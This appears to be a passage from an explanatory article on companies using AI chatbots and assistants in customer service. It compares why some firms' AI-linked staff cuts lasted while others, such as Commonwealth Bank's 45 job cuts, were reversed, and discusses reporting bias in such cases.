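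Firms can use AI both to answer customers and to assist representatives. Commonwealth Bank's system answers some customers itself, and when a representative takes over, it summarises the conversation and suggests replies. Assistance also reduces the number of people a firm needs, so many of the savings a firm reports from "AI in customer service" may come from helping representatives rather than from a bot resolving customers' problems.

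### What the lasting cuts have in common

The clearest difference between the cuts that lasted and the one that didn't is timing. Commonwealth Bank announced the 45 job cuts about a month after its voice bot went live, too soon to know whether calls would stay down. The bank's chat system, by contrast, had been running for about 20 months when the reports of job losses at Nutun appeared. Microsoft's workforce shrank over several years while its reported savings grew by half. A firm that reduces staff gradually can stop when queues get longer, instead of having to admit a mistake and rehire people it dismissed all at once.

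By this standard, Uber's cut is riskier than Microsoft's, because Uber removed people partly to prepare for changes it had not yet made. The cut may still work out, because demand for support is easier to forecast for a service with few seasonal surprises, and a 10% cut is small enough for turnover to hide whether it was too large or too small.

The firms also started with requests that suit a bot, such as Xbox faults at Microsoft and receipts at Hyatt. According to OpenAI, Klarna's bot could manage refunds and returns, so it could finish some requests that a bot without account access would have had to pass to a person. Most of the complaints Leggett describes concern more complicated questions. Ashish Nagar, whose company Level AI sells customer-service software, told UC Today that "it's the API, not the AI" that holds firms back. An API is a connection that lets one program use another.

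An easy way to reach a person probably also helps, but the evidence from these firms is thin. Commonwealth Bank built warm handovers into its chat system, and Klarna decided in 2025 that it needed more staff for customers who wanted to talk to a person. Neither company has shown that customers with an easier route to a person contacted support again less often or remained customers longer. Alibaba's experiment provides better evidence.

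Some cuts may last because the affected workers have no way to reverse them. The 45 employees in Australia had a union that could dispute the bank's call figures and take the matter to a tribunal. The contractors in South Africa worked for another company, so the bank could reduce its contract without making anyone redundant itself. If the chat service had become worse after they left, nobody could have forced the bank to take them back. A lasting cut is therefore only moderate evidence that the bot does the work well.

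There are too few firms to tell these explanations apart. Commonwealth Bank's two sets of cuts differed in timing, channel and who lost their jobs, and Microsoft differs from the bank in nearly every respect. To find out whether gradual cuts work better than sudden ones, a firm with many similar call centres would have to try both.

### Successes and reversals both make good stories

The firms with the largest reported savings have an interest in reporting them. Microsoft and Salesforce sell the software they credit for the savings, and Klarna's claims appeared in announcements to customers and investors. A company that dropped a bot after a disappointing pilot has little reason to publicize the result.

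The Finance Sector Union called the bank's reversal of 45 job cuts a huge win, and reporters used it as a warning to other firms. It became a standard example of failed automation, although the bank's later cuts affected several times as many people. Klarna is another, even though it says its bot does more work than before. In Gartner's survey, only 7% of service leaders said they had rehired people after earlier reductions.

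In what may be the most common outcome, a firm introduces a bot, leaves some vacancies unfilled and moves a few people to other work, and its customers notice little beyond a new chat window. Such firms announce neither a success nor a reversal, so they appear only in surveys and employment figures. Those sources are therefore a better guide to the typical firm than any of the cases here.
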